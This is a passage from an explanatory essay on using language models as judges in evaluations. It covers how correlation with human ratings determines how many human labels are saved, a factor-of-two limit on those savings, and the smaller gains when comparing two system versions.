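| 0.9 | 73 | 5.26 labels |

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no verdicts, no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better if the labelled answers are a random sample. If people label some of the answers, a judge with an offset of 20 points and a correlation of 0.8 is therefore more useful than one with no offset and a correlation of 0.5.

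Neither the rate of agreement nor a small average offset can replace correlation in determining whether a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good, and a judge passes a random 90% of them without reading them. The judge has no average offset and agrees with people 82% of the time, but its correlation with their ratings is zero and it does not reduce the number of labels needed.

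The formula also applies to average scores on a numerical scale, though the proof that no method can do better covers only yes/no verdicts. The essay judges had an average correlation of about 0.515, so using them, including the harsh ones, could reduce the number of human marks needed to estimate a class average by about 27%.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that r² cannot exceed one half when the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the success rate of the model it evaluates. Such a judge can at most double the value of each human label.

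For example, suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and a judge is right about 900 of the 1,000. Its 100 mistakes do the least harm if it catches every bad answer and fails 100 good ones. Even then, half of the answers it fails are good. Its r² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. This value approaches 2 only as the model's success rate approaches 100%.

The condition compares the judge's agreement to the model's success rate, so it tests whether the judge does better than someone who assumes every answer is good. If judging is much easier than answering, the limit may not apply to a weak model. A judge that makes only half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to 4. For models that fail most of the time, the same argument applies with good and bad reversed. If a model solves 30% of problems, the limit holds for judges that are right no more than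 70% of the time.

Real savings were usually below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to judge six models on MMLU. The best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the saving with GPT-4 as judge was below a factor of two for each of six models, including some much weaker than GPT-4.

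Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts increased the savings. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor was slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger. These models are old, but the limit depends on how a judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it also applies when newer judges evaluate newer models.

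Savings are often smaller still when the aim is to compare two versions of a system. Both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has fewer real differences to detect. Li shows that, for a judge that treats both versions alike, the extra value of each label is multiplied by

(1 − correlation between the versions' true outcomes) / (1 − correlation between the judge's errors on them)

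Suppose a judge makes each label worth 1.6 labels when estimating one version's success rate, a gain of 0.6. When estimating the difference between two versions, the gain falls to 0.18 if their true outcomes have a correlation of 0.7 and the judge's errors on them are unrelated. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, adding a judge narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have.
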